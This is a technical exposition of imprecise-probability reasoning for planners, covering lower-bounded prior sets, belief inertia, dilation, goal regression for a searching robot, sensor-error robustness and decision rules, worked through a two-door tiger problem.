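After one left sound, the lower probability of "left" is 0.255 / (0.255 + 0.045 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.255 / 0.36, or about 0.708, where 0.255 is 0.3 × 0.85. For several sounds, P(o | s) is the product of the probabilities of each sound given s. After two left sounds, P(o | s) is 0.85² = 0.7225 for "left" and 0.15² = 0.0225 for "right".

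| Lead of left sounds | Lowest probability of "left" | Highest | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.930 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.987 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

The odds of "left" initially range from 3/7 to 7/3, so the upper end is 49/9, or about 5.4, times the lower end. Each left sound multiplies both ends by 17/3, or about 5.7, so their ratio never changes. The probability range narrows only because both ends approach certainty. One left sound is just enough to overcome the gap between the most extreme priors, since it raises the lowest probability of "left" to 0.708, slightly above the previous highest of 0.7. A right sound then cancels the left one and restores the original range.

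With three or more states, the planner should store its original bounds and all the evidence so far, and apply the formula to those. Take the three-door bounds of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, with a slack of 0.2, and suppose an observation has probability 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1 if the tiger is behind the left, middle or right door. The posterior probabilities then range from 0.729 to 0.868 for the left door, 0.099 to 0.229 for the middle and 0.033 to 0.099 for the right. A planner that kept only the three new lower bounds would have a slack of 0.139 and would allow the right door a probability of up to 0.172, although no prior in the original set gives it more than 0.099.

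The formula is a special case of a theorem that Larry Wasserman and Joseph Kadane published in 1990. The theorem covers every prior set whose upper probability is *concave*, meaning that the upper probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B" add up to at most the sum of the upper probabilities of A and B. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) extends the theorem to planners who are also unsure of the observation probabilities. *Hidden Markov Models With Set-Valued Parameters* (Mauá, Antonucci and de Campos, 2016) gives an efficient algorithm for bounding the probability of the current state when the state changes over time and every probability in the model is known only to lie in a set.

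The usual method is to update every prior in the set, which statisticians call the *generalized Bayes rule*. The priors generally disagree about how probable the observation was (a left sound has probability 0.36 under the prior of 0.3 and 0.64 under the prior of 0.7), and it isn't obvious how to handle that disagreement. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* compares the usual method with two others. Dempster's rule gets a new upper probability by dividing the highest probability of the event and the observation together by the highest probability of the observation. The Geometric rule does the same with the lowest probabilities to get a new lower one. Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule can contradict each other, with one narrowing a range that the other widens. The generalized Bayes rule never exposes the planner to a sure loss, but it is the most prone of the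 three to dilation, in which every possible observation would widen the range.

### Why a bound of zero never rises

If every state in A has a lower bound of zero, the numerator is zero whatever the observation, so the lower probability of A stays at zero forever. A planner that starts out completely ignorant of the tiger's location has a lower bound of zero on each door. Its probability range for each door is 0 to 1, and it is still 0 to 1 after a thousand sounds from the left.

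Evidence changes nearly every prior in that set. Four left sounds raise a prior of 0.01 on "left" to 0.912. But for any amount of evidence, the set also contains priors so extreme that they barely change. Ten left sounds raise a prior of about 3 in 100 million only to one half, and smaller priors stay below that. The range of probabilities therefore does not move, which philosophers call *belief inertia*.

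Evidence may leave the bounds unchanged. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses this problem using the philosopher James Joyce's example of a coin of unknown bias. The evidence doesn't favour any distribution over the possible biases, so a person who wants to go exactly as far as the evidence must include them all, and then no number of flips changes the range for the next one. Joyce accepts this result. Vallinder replies that someone who admits every prior compatible with the evidence, before having much evidence, will have ranges that stay fixed in this way for almost everything. Avoiding this means excluding some compatible priors, so the choice of prior set is partly a matter of judgement. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds the problem that a person's final beliefs may depend on whether they first thought of a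 new possibility before or after they got the evidence.

Learning is impossible only when the lower bound is zero, so a planner that can defend any positive bound avoids the problem. With a bound of 0.01 on "left", a left lead of five raises the lower probability to 0.983. With a bound of 0.0001, a lead of seven raises it to 0.949. Dividing the bound by 100 adds fewer than three sounds to the lead needed to reach a given lower probability, because each sound multiplies the odds.

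### Learning from counts

Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* (1996) starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of each possible next observation, but the range still narrows as evidence arrives. The model is for repeated draws from the same source, such as marbles from a closed bag, where the proportion of each colour is unknown. A Dirichlet distribution is a standard prior over such proportions. It works like a stock of imaginary earlier draws, to which the planner adds the real ones. The prior set contains every Dirichlet distribution with the same total number s of imaginary draws, however they are divided among the colours.

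As Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains, if a of n real draws were red, the probability that the next is red lies between

a / (n + s) and (a + s) / (n + s).

The probability of red is lowest if none of the s imaginary draws are red and highest if all of them are. In Walley's example, the draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. With s = 2, the range is 0.125 to 0.375 for red, 0.25 to 0.5 for green and 0.375 to 0.625 for blue. Before the first draw, each range was 0 to 1. After n draws, each range has width s/(n + s), which is 0.25 for six draws and about 0.02 for a hundred.

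These ranges don't depend on how the planner groups the colours, but the probabilities from an even prior over the proportions do. After the same six draws, that prior gives red a probability of 2/8 if the categories are "red" and "other", and 2/9 if they are red, green and blue. The range also narrows as the planner sees more draws. With two colours, it is 0 to 1 before any draws and 0.495 to 0.505 after a hundred of each, while an even prior gives one half in both cases.

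The planner can learn because s is limited, which excludes the priors that would need enormous amounts of evidence to move. If s is close to zero, one red marble is almost enough to convince the planner that all the marbles are red. As s grows without limit, the set comes to contain every prior and, in Bernard's words, "You never learn anything!" Fixing s commits the planner to a claim about the bag. With s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of more than one third that the first two marbles have the same colour, which a completely ignorant planner could not assert.

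The counts also give lower bounds like those in the two-door problem, with a slack of s/(n + s). With s = 2, records of only three earlier tigers give a slack of 0.4. If two were on the left and one on the right, the bounds would be 0.4 and 0.2.

However, the records must be free of error. Some priors in the set assign almost all their probability to the hypothesis that no tiger is ever on the left. Seeing one tiger on the left rules out that hypothesis. But if the records come from listening, a left sound has probability 0.15 even when the tiger is on the right, so under these priors every left sound can be explained as an error. The range for the next tiger then stays at 0 to 1 however long the records are, even if listening were wrong only once in a million times.

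### What no data can revise

Suppose each possible observation is equally likely in either of two states. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two states' probabilities by the same factor after each observation, so their ratio stays what it was in the prior.

Suppose the room behind the left door has a front cage and a back cage, and a tiger sounds the same in either. The bound of 0.3 on "left" splits into 0.1 for the front cage and 0.2 for the back, and the slack stays at 0.4. At first, the probability that the tiger is in the front cage is between 0.1 and 0.5. After a very long run of left sounds, the planner is practically certain that the tiger is on the left, but the range for the front cage has widened to between 0.143 and 0.714, and more listening won't narrow it.

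Economists and statisticians call this situation *partial identification*, and they call the set of possibilities that no amount of data can rule out the *identified set*. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) considers a policy that has been studied in one population and that a government wants to use in another. The effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, and the effect in the target population is within 1 of it. Even if perfectly reliable data show that the study effect was 2, the target effect could be anywhere between 1 and 3. Beliefs about where it lies in that interval come entirely from the prior.

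Lim uses the example to ask when averaging the posteriors over the possible data recovers the prior set. A single prior is always recovered this way. For a set of priors that agree on the probabilities of the data, Lim proves that this happens exactly when the set can be built by taking a set of beliefs on each identified set and mixing them with the weights that the priors agree on. The priors may disagree about what the data cannot reveal, as long as a prior's beliefs within one identified set don't restrict its beliefs within another.

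The set fails the test if the government also believes that the average effect in the target population is exactly zero. Suppose the two study results are equally likely and the data are perfectly reliable. The lowest expected effect is 1 after a good result and −3 after a bad one. These average to −1, although every prior in the set has an expected effect of zero. The 1 comes from a prior under which the target effect is 1 or −1, and the −3 from a prior under which it is 3 or −3. No single prior gives both values, but a planner that looks for the worst case after each result will use both. Lim concludes that choosing by the worst case after the data arrive is justified only when the set passes the test.

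### When every observation widens the range

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) restates the standard example of dilation, which Walley gave. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss is fair, but nobody knows how the second depends on the first. The second might always match the first, always differ from it, or do anything in between. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly one half.

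Suppose two coin tosses each have a 0.5 probability of heads, but how they depend on each other is unknown. The probability x that both land heads can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the first lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is x/0.5 = 2x. If it lands tails, the probability is 1 − 2x. Either way, the range is 0 to 1, so the observer knows in advance that seeing the first toss will replace an exact probability of 0.5 with this range. In general, an observation *dilates* an event if, whatever the result, the new range for the event's probability contains the old one and is wider.

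The same thing happens in less artificial cases. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004), a doctor knows the probability that a patient has tuberculosis rather than flu, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which, or by how much. Updating every distribution that fits what the doctor knows gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of tuberculosis, whatever the address. In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that the observation creates no new uncertainty. The doctor never knew how the address and the disease were related, and the exact probability had hidden this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, but dilation can still lead a planner to abandon its plan halfway, and some philosophers count it as an objection to using ranges at all.

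Dilation cannot happen in the two-door problem, or in any problem with two states and known observation probabilities. Under the lowest prior in the range, 0.3, a left sound has probability 0.36 and gives a posterior of 0.708, while a right sound has probability 0.64 and gives a posterior of 0.070. The average posterior is 0.36 × 0.708 + 0.64 × 0.070 = 0.3, because the posteriors from a single prior always average to that prior. So unless the observation is uninformative, some result must raise this prior above 0.3. With two states, a higher prior always leads to a higher posterior after the same observation, so the lowest prior also gives the lowest posterior. After the result that raises the lowest prior, the whole posterior range therefore lies above 0.3 and cannot contain the prior range.

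With more states, the prior that gives an event its lowest probability before an observation may not do so afterward, and dilation becomes possible even when the observation probabilities are known. Suppose the planner can ask a keeper where the tiger is, and the keeper is either honest or a liar. There are four states, each with a lower bound of 0.15, so the slack is 0.4 and "left" still has a range of 0.3 to 0.7. If the keeper answers "left", either the keeper is honest and the tiger is on the left, or the keeper is lying and the tiger is on the right. The lower probability of "left" becomes 0.15/(0.15 + 0.15 + 0.4) = 0.214, and the upper becomes 0.786. The answer "right" gives the same range, so either answer leaves the planner knowing less about where the tiger is.

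Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out in 1993 when this happens. A necessary condition is that the set contain at least one distribution under which the event and the observation are independent. If every distribution agrees on the direction of the link, for example that the keeper is more likely to answer "left" when the tiger is on the left, the observation cannot dilate the event. For sets that come from lower bounds, they also have an exact condition. Let p₀ be the reference prior (the bounds scaled up to sum to 1), B one of two possible observations, and d the amount by which the probability of "A and B" under p₀ exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. If d is zero or positive, dilation occurs exactly when

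κ > d / (p₀(A) · p₀(not B)) and κ > d / (p₀(not A) · p₀(B)).

With equal bounds on all four states, d is zero, so any slack causes dilation. If the reference prior instead makes the keeper honest with probability 0.8 wherever the tiger is, d is 0.15, both thresholds are 0.6, and a slack of 0.4 is too small for dilation. The probability that the tiger is on the left then ranges from 0.343 to 0.914 after the answer "left", and from 0.086 to 0.657 after "right". At a slack of 0.4, dilation occurs when the reference probability of honesty is between 0.3 and 0.7. A keeper who lies with probability 0.8 is as useful as one who is honest with probability 0.8, because the planner can reverse the answer.

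Wasserman and Seidenfeld also consider a person who gives exact probabilities to groups of states but none within the groups. Suppose the unknown is a coin's chance of heads, and the person divides the scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals, each with probability 0.1. One toss then dilates only the two middle intervals. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability of 0.1 becomes a range of 0.074 to 0.109 after heads, or 0.093 to 0.130 after tails. At most two intervals dilate however many there are, so dividing the scale more finely shrinks the affected part. More generally, a group cannot dilate if some observation is more probable under every state in the group than under any state outside it.

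Whether evidence widens the bounds can depend more on the shape of the prior set than on its size. For sets centred on an even distribution over an interval, Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that density-ratio classes, which limit the ratios between probabilities, are the only ones in which no event ever dilates. But if the planner can also toss independent coins, some event dilates whenever the set leaves any event without an exact probability. In the two-door problem, suppose the planner tosses a fair coin without looking, and someone reports only whether the coin matches the door, with heads matching "left" and tails matching "right". If they match, the probability of heads equals the probability of "left", and if they don't, it equals the probability of "right". Either way, the probability of heads dilates from exactly one half to a range of 0.3 to 0.7.

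The report leaves the range for the tiger at 0.3 to 0.7, so a planner who cares only about the tiger loses nothing by hearing it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects events that people care about, but they knew of a few real cases. One was in an expert system, a program that reasons from coded expert knowledge. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann suggested not collecting the information that caused the dilation there.

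## How much prior probability does a plan need before it may go ahead?

Bayes' rule gives a new belief from a prior and an observation. A planner can also use it in reverse to find the minimum prior it needs to reach a desired final confidence, such as a probability of at least 0.95 that an object is in its place. If the planner's lower bound is at least as high as this minimum, every prior in the set meets the requirement, and the plan may go ahead.

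### Goals that are regions of belief space

In 2013, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez published a household robot planner whose goals are conditions on the robot's belief, for example "the cup is in the cupboard with probability at least 0.95". The beliefs that satisfy this condition form a region of belief space. If the cup has three possible locations, belief space is a triangle, and the region is a smaller triangle at the corner where the cup is certain to be in the cupboard. The region has the same form as a prior set with lower bounds of 0.95 on the cupboard and zero on the other locations, which leaves a slack of 0.05.

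Another kind of condition requires only that some location, no matter which, has a probability of at least 0.95. Its region consists of all three corners. The robot needs conditions like this because it can't tell in advance what it will see. Before opening the cupboard, it can plan to learn where the cup is, but it can't plan to learn that the cup is in the cupboard.

The planner uses *goal regression*, searching backwards from the goal region. For each action, it computes the *pre-image*, the set of beliefs from which the action would lead into the goal region. It then computes the pre-images of those sets, and so on, until one contains the robot's current belief. In *Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression*, Belle and Levesque developed a related method that reduces questions about a belief after noisy actions and observations to questions about the initial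 belief.

### What a look requires

Suppose the robot looks at a location. If the object is there, the robot detects it with probability d, and if it isn't, the robot still reports a detection with probability f. A detection therefore multiplies the odds that the object is there by d/f. To end with a probability of at least t, the robot needs prior odds of at least t/(1 − t) divided by d/f. As a probability, that is

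least prior = t · f / (t · f + (1 − t) · d).

In Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's example, the robot has a 0.2 probability of missing an object that is present and a 0.1 probability of detecting one that is absent. So d is 0.8, f is 0.1, and each detection multiplies the odds that the object is present by 8. The target probability of 0.95 means odds of 19, so a plan that relies on one detection needs prior odds of 19/8 = 2.375, or a prior probability of 0.704. If the errors of separate looks are independent, each further detection divides the required prior odds by 8.

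| Detections in a row | Least prior for a final 0.95 | Chance of getting them all at that prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | – |
| 1 | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The tiny priors in the middle column are enough only if the robot gets the detections it plans for. A robot that gives a location a prior of 0.036 and plans three looks there will be right to believe the object is there if it sees it three times, but 98 times in 100 that won't happen. The planner accounts for this by giving each look a cost of 1 for the action plus −log of the probability of a detection, so less likely detections add more to the cost. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan balances few actions against a good chance that all the hoped-for results occur. An earlier paper, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's *Domain and Plan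 Representation for Task and Motion Planning in Uncertain Domains*, instead divided the action's cost by the probability of the hoped-for result. For a robot looking for a ringing alarm, checking a room therefore had a cost of 1.25 if its probability was 0.8 and 5 if it was 0.2.

The chance of a detection rises with the prior, so a planner with only a lower bound on the prior can use it to calculate an upper bound on the cost of the look.

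The formula treats all the other locations alike. If false detections are more common in some states than in others, the planner must use the highest rate, because the probability left unassigned by its lower bounds might all belong to the most misleading state. Suppose a similar mug usually sits next to the cup on the shelf, and the robot mistakes the mug for the cup with probability 0.4. A detection then multiplies the odds by only 2 in the worst case, and the lower bound on the probability of the cup's location must be at least 0.905 before a single look.

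### What a move requires

Moving an object changes the world, and the robot may fail at it. In the example, an attempt to carry the object from location C to location A succeeds with probability 0.8 if the object is at C, and otherwise leaves it where it was. Afterwards, the probability of A is

0.8 × (the earlier probability of C) + (the earlier probability of A).

The planner drops the second term and requires only that 0.8 times the probability of C reach the target. For a target of 0.704, C needs a probability of 0.880. For a target of 0.95, C would need an impossible probability of 1.19, so a plan that moves the object must look at it afterwards. A plan that looks at C, moves the object to A and then looks at A needs a prior of 0.477 on C, which comes from applying the formula for a look to 0.880.

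Dropping the second term makes the condition stricter than necessary. A robot with 0.8 on C and 0.1 on A would fail the requirement of 0.880 on C, even though it would have 0.74 on A after the move. A planner with lower bounds on both locations can keep the term and require that 0.8 · ℓ(C) + ℓ(A) be at least 0.704. Any probability the bounds leave unassigned might be on the third location, so it doesn't count toward this total.

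### The example run, with the thresholds recomputed

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe a robot that needs a probability of 0.95 that the object is at A. It starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C. Their search diagram shows that the probability for A must be 0.667 before one look at A and 0.1 before two, but these numbers don't follow from the error rates in the text. Both can be reproduced by replacing 0.8, the chance of seeing the object when it is there, with 0.9, the chance of correctly seeing nothing, in the numerator of their formula. With the stated error rates, a robot that started at 0.667 and saw the object would reach only 0.941.

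Under the recomputed thresholds, the robot's first plan is still to look at A twice. This plan requires A to have a probability of at least 0.229, which it does, and costs 3.87, compared with 4.36 for looking at C, moving the object and looking at A. The robot looks at A and sees nothing, and its probabilities become 0.087, 0.261 and 0.652. A no longer meets the requirement, so the robot switches to the plan of looking at C, moving the object and looking at A. It looks at C and again sees nothing, and the probabilities become 0.176, 0.529 and 0.294.

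In the published run, the robot then goes back to A, because 0.176 is above 0.1. It sees nothing there, finds the object at B, carries it to A and looks once more, which raises the probability of A to 0.960. With the correct requirement of 0.229, the robot would have gone straight to B and looked one time fewer, and the final probability of A would have been 0.962.

The thresholds are used to rank plans at the start and to decide when the robot should give one up. The robot continues with a plan, even after a failed step, as long as its belief stays inside one of the plan's pre-images. When the belief leaves all of them, the robot makes a new plan. The paper therefore accepts rough models in the search, but it requires the belief to be as accurate as possible because the belief is the robot's only record of what it has done and seen.

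### The same question for the two doors

A designer chooses a target such as 0.95, but in the two-door problem the payoffs determine the target. Opening the right door gains 10 if the tiger is on the left and loses 100 if it isn't, so the expected payoff is positive only if the probability of "left" is above 100/110 = 10/11, or about 0.909. That probability corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and each left sound divides the prior odds needed to reach it by 17/3.

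Opening is better than leaving if its expected reward is positive, but listening again first can be better still. Opening is the best choice only when the probability is at least 0.983, the figure in the first table of plans. The planner can regress this threshold as well.

| Left sounds, none from the right | Least prior on "left" for opening to pay | Least prior for opening to be the best choice |
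|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.912 |
| 2 | 0.238 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.054 |

After two sounds, the bound of 0.3 exceeds the value in the middle column, and opening the right door is worth 2.5 even under the least favourable prior. The bound exceeds the value in the last column after three sounds. At a lead of two, opening the door now is better for priors in the set above 0.647, and listening again is better for those below it.

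A planner that only has to guarantee it won't lose money can use a much weaker bound if it listens longer. A bound of 0.052 is enough with three sounds, and 0.010 is enough with four. A bound of zero is never enough, however long the planner listens.

### When the sensor's error rates are uncertain too

The required prior depends on d/f, and people rarely know d and f exactly. Suppose the robot's designer can say only that the sensor misses an object at most 30 percent of the time and reports one falsely at most 20 percent of the time. The least favourable sensor in that range has both error rates at their maximum, and a detection from it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. To reach a final probability of 0.95, the prior then has to be 0.844 before one detection, 0.608 before two and 0.307 before three. With the exact rates, the required priors were 0.704, 0.229 and 0.036. Uncertainty about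 the sensor matters more when a plan relies on repeated looks, because the error rates enter the calculation once per look.

Those figures still assume that each look errs independently. If the robot mistakes a shadow for the object, it will probably do so again from the same spot, and the second detection then adds no evidence. With fully shared errors, the requirement stays at 0.844 however often the robot looks. Even a small proportion of shared errors limits how far repeated looks can lower the requirement. Suppose that in 2 percent of the cases where the object is absent, something at the location triggers a detection every time. Then no run of detections can multiply the odds by more than 50, so the required prior odds can never fall below 19/50, a probability of 0.275.

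Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) address the reverse question in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. Given a finished plan and a model of the sensor, they compute how far the sensor's probabilities can drift before the plan loses more than a given share of its value. Allowing more drift never improves the worst case, so they can find the limit by bisection, with one worst-case evaluation of the plan at each step.

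In the original tiger problem, where listening is right with probability 0.85, a drift of 0.0031 in the sensor's probabilities is enough to reduce the plan's value by 5 percent. A drift of 0.0149 reduces it by 25 percent, and a drift of 0.0469 by 85 percent. The plan therefore loses most of its value if the sensor is right 80 percent of the time instead of 85.

That plan opens a door at a lead of two, which explains much of its fragility. In the two-door problem, plan 2/2 loses 5 percent of its value when accuracy drops by about 0.0035. Plan 3/3 loses 5 percent only when accuracy drops by about 0.0097, and it remains better than leaving until accuracy falls to 0.744. Listening for a third sound was already worthwhile at the stated accuracy, and it also nearly triples the plan's tolerance for error.

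Kraske and colleagues found a similar contrast in a quality-control example. They compared an inspection plan written for a machine that classifies parts correctly 99 percent of the time with one written for a machine that is correct about 90 percent of the time. Each plan let through about one faulty part in a hundred when used with the machine it was written for, but the plan for the less accurate machine tolerated far more additional error.

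Other plans hardly depend on the sensor. In a cancer-screening model, the plan is worth 98.5 quality-adjusted life years with a test that misses 20 percent of early cancers. If a designer accepts a loss of about 48 of those years, the test can be arbitrarily bad. Most of the value comes from years in which the patient has no cancer, which the test cannot improve.

How much error a plan can tolerate also depends on whether the error can vary with earlier readings. In one example, a rover measures the size and then the texture of the sand in a corridor, which it can cross if the sand is large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If the rover has read the size correctly, misreading "angular" as "smooth" sends it into the corridor. If it has misread the size as small, the same misreading of the texture keeps it out. A fixed tendency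 to misread texture therefore hurts after a correct size reading but helps after an incorrect one, while an error that can depend on the size reading can hurt after both. For a 10 percent loss of value, the plan tolerates a drift of 0.108 if the error is fixed and 0.101 if it can depend on the earlier reading.

In the second, more pessimistic case, computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while for fixed errors it can grow exponentially. The algorithm for the pessimistic case handled a model with 1.5 million states in about half an hour.

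The analysis assumes the prior is known exactly. A planner with only lower bounds can set a minimum acceptable value for the plan and run the analysis once at each corner of the set of priors the bounds allow. For any sensor, the plan's value is lowest at a corner, so the smallest of the resulting tolerances holds for the whole set.

### How many attempts a search can take

A planner that acts on its best guess and replans each time the guess fails could in principle replan forever. The MIT paper *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on replanning for problems in which a robot searches for something that doesn't move, using a sensor that makes no errors. In the paper, a planner is *δ-prior-efficient* if every new plan, carried out to the end, would inspect places that the robot hasn't yet ruled out and that had a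 total prior probability of at least δ.

If a plan fails, the object was in none of the places the robot inspected, so the robot can rule out at least δ of the prior. This can happen at most 1/δ times before the prior is used up. The robot may need one more attempt for places that had probability zero, so the maximum is 1/δ, rounded up, plus one. The paper's planner has δ = 1/6 and so needs at most seven attempts. A planner that requires a path through every possible location has δ = 1, but its plans are long. The paper's planner heads for the single most probable location, which makes each plan shorter but requires more of them.

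This argument uses only lower bounds on the prior. If the lower bounds for the places in each plan add up to at least δ, the limit holds for every prior in the set. The limit is most useful when there are many or infinitely many possible places, since a search of three rooms ends after three rooms anyway.

The conditions are strict, though. If looking in one place can make another inaccessible, as when a door locks behind the robot, the planner may be unable to search the remaining places. The proof also fails if even one inspection can give a false negative, because the inspected place would then keep some of its probability.

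The same paper covers rules that depend on what an agent believes, such as "make sure the user has everything they need before they leave the house", and tests one in a simulated scavenger hunt. An agent in a building with three to six rooms must find a hint, go to the floor marker the hint describes and declare its guess. It fails if it hits a wall, guesses the wrong marker or guesses before it is certain. In the terms used above, the guess has a required probability of 1.

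They had the planner solve many such problems offline, with access to the simulator, and trained a neural network to imitate it from raw images. The network has no explicit belief, only a memory of what it has seen. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for getting closer to the hint and then to the right marker, succeeded at most 5 percent of the time, even though they had more simulated experience. One of them found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it.

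Each method was run with a single random seed, but the gap is so wide that this is unlikely to explain it. It is less certain how well the network's imitation of the planner carries over to vague hints and larger buildings. The network succeeded more than 60 percent of the time with deliberately vague hints, such as a description of a triangle as a capital A without its crossbar. It solved 80 percent of buildings with eight rooms, 50 percent with twelve and 36 percent with eighteen. The planner follows the rule by construction, but the network has only learned to follow it, and the paper leaves a formal guarantee for the network to later work.

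### Keeping to a probability along the way

Some planners set a minimum probability only for reaching the goal. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) describes a planner that must find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with probability at least θ, without any observations along the way. In the paper's running example, a robot and a block can each be in one of two locations. The robot starts at the first with probability 0.9. The block is also at the first with probability 0.7 if the robot is there and 0.2 if it isn't. When the robot tries to carry the block across, both arrive with probability 0.7, the robot arrives without the block with probability 0.2, and neither moves with probability 0.1.

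Suppose the block must end up at the second location with probability at least θ = 0.9. Carrying it once succeeds with probability 0.791, which is too low, but carrying it, walking back and carrying again succeeds with probability 0.937. The chance of success, like the value of a plan, depends on the prior because it is a weighted average over the starting states. For the second plan, it is 1 if the block is already at the second location, 0.91 if robot and block both start at the first, and 0.7 if only the block does. If the designer trusts only nine tenths of each starting probability, leaving a slack of 0.1, the plan's lowest chance of success is 0.9 × 0.937 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.914, which is still enough. With a slack of 0.2 it is 0.890, and the robot needs an even longer plan.

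There are several ways to impose a probability requirement on a robot that observes as it goes. The mildest applies the requirement only on average over everything the robot might see, so some individual actions can fall short of it. In the two-door problem, under the even prior, Plan 2/3 opens the safe door with probability 0.982, which meets an average requirement of 0.98. But whenever the robot opens the right door after a left lead of two, its belief that the door is safe is only 0.970. The cases where it waits for a lead of three raise the average above 0.98.

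Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, require the probability of being safe to meet the threshold at every future belief, not just on average. Their planner builds a tree of possible actions and observations. As soon as it reaches a belief where that probability is below the threshold, it deletes the action that led there and corrects the values of the earlier actions. If time runs out, the remaining tree contains only actions that have passed the test so far. Earlier methods that used an averaged constraint could guarantee it only in the limit of unlimited computing time.

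They also apply the test to the belief after an action but before the next observation. The planner can sample only a few of the possible observations, and all of those might lead to beliefs that pass. The belief before the observation is the average of the beliefs that could follow it, so if it fails, at least one possible observation must lead to a belief that fails too.

A probability threshold doesn't account for how bad the unsafe cases are. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the average cost at each step with the average over the worst part of the belief, called the *conditional value at risk*. Opening the right door with a belief of 0.97 that it is safe has an average reward of 6.7. The worst 5 percent of the belief includes 3 points where the tiger is behind that door and 2 where it isn't, and the average reward over that 5 percent is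 −56.

A plan can also be fairly safe at each step but risky overall. A robot that is safe with probability 0.95 at each of twenty steps would complete them all safely only 36 percent of the time if the risks were independent. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) therefore guarantees a probability of safety over a stretch of time. It uses separate controllers for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe, because avoiding a collision takes fast reactions while gathering information takes foresight. In the paper's experiments, including one with a robot that locates itself by bumping into walls, this approach was safer and succeeded more often than planners that search a single tree for everything.

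Their guarantee uses *conformal prediction*, which scores a sample of comparable cases by how badly they went, ranks them, and takes a high-ranking score as the limit for the next case. It needs at least nineteen cases for a probability of 0.95. The method is valid only if the next case comes from the same distribution as the sample. If the robot simulates its sample from an initial belief that gives its true position too little probability, the real journey comes from a different distribution and the 0.95 guarantee no longer holds.

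## How should one choose when the priors in the set disagree?

If the lower bounds are high enough, the same plan is best under every prior in the set, and the planner can follow it. In the two-door problem the bounds of 0.3 are too low for that. Plan 3/2 is best under some priors in the set, 3/3 under others and 2/3 under the rest, so the planner needs a further rule to choose between them. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) divides the usual rules into two groups. Some rank all the options from best to worst and so always give an answer, while others only discard options and may leave several.

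### Rules that rank every option

Let E_p(d) be the expected value of option d under prior p, and let low(d) and high(d) be the lowest and highest values of E_p(d) over the prior set.

Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses the option with the highest low(d). For the two doors, this is plan 3/3, at 5.16. Troffaes compares this rule to a game against an opponent who picks the prior that minimises the planner's expected gain. No plan can guarantee more than 5.16, because the set includes the even prior, under which no plan is worth more than 5.16.

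Under the best-case rule, the planner chooses the option with the highest high(d). Plan 2/3 and its mirror image, 3/2, tie at 5.38, ahead of 2/4 at 5.27 and 3/3 at 5.16. The planner therefore has to pick one of two plans that lean in opposite directions, with no basis for preferring either.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, write it as

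η · low(d) + (1 − η) · high(d),

where η is a *caution parameter* between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the worst-case rule, and at η = 0 it is the best-case rule. Plan 2/3 scores 5.38 − 1.63η, which is below 5.16 as soon as η exceeds 0.13. Only a very optimistic planner would choose anything but 3/3.

The *minimax regret* rule goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage. In the version for sets of priors, an option's regret under a prior is the gap between its value and that of the best option under the same prior. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best value is a convex function of the prior and the option's own value is linear, so regret is convex and its largest value always occurs at a corner of the set. Plan 3/3 has a regret of 0.22 both at 0.7, where plan 2/3 is best, and at 0.3, where plan 3/2 is best. Plan 2/3 has no regret at 0.7 but a regret of 1.63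 at 0.3, and plan 2/4 has a regret of 2.47 at 0.3. The planner therefore chooses 3/3 again.

### Rules that may leave several options

The most lenient rule is *interval dominance*. The planner discards a plan only if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other plan. Plan 3/3 is always worth 5.16, so the planner discards every plan that can't reach 5.16. This eliminates plan 1/4, whose highest value is 1.79, but not 2/4 or 4/2, which can reach 5.27.

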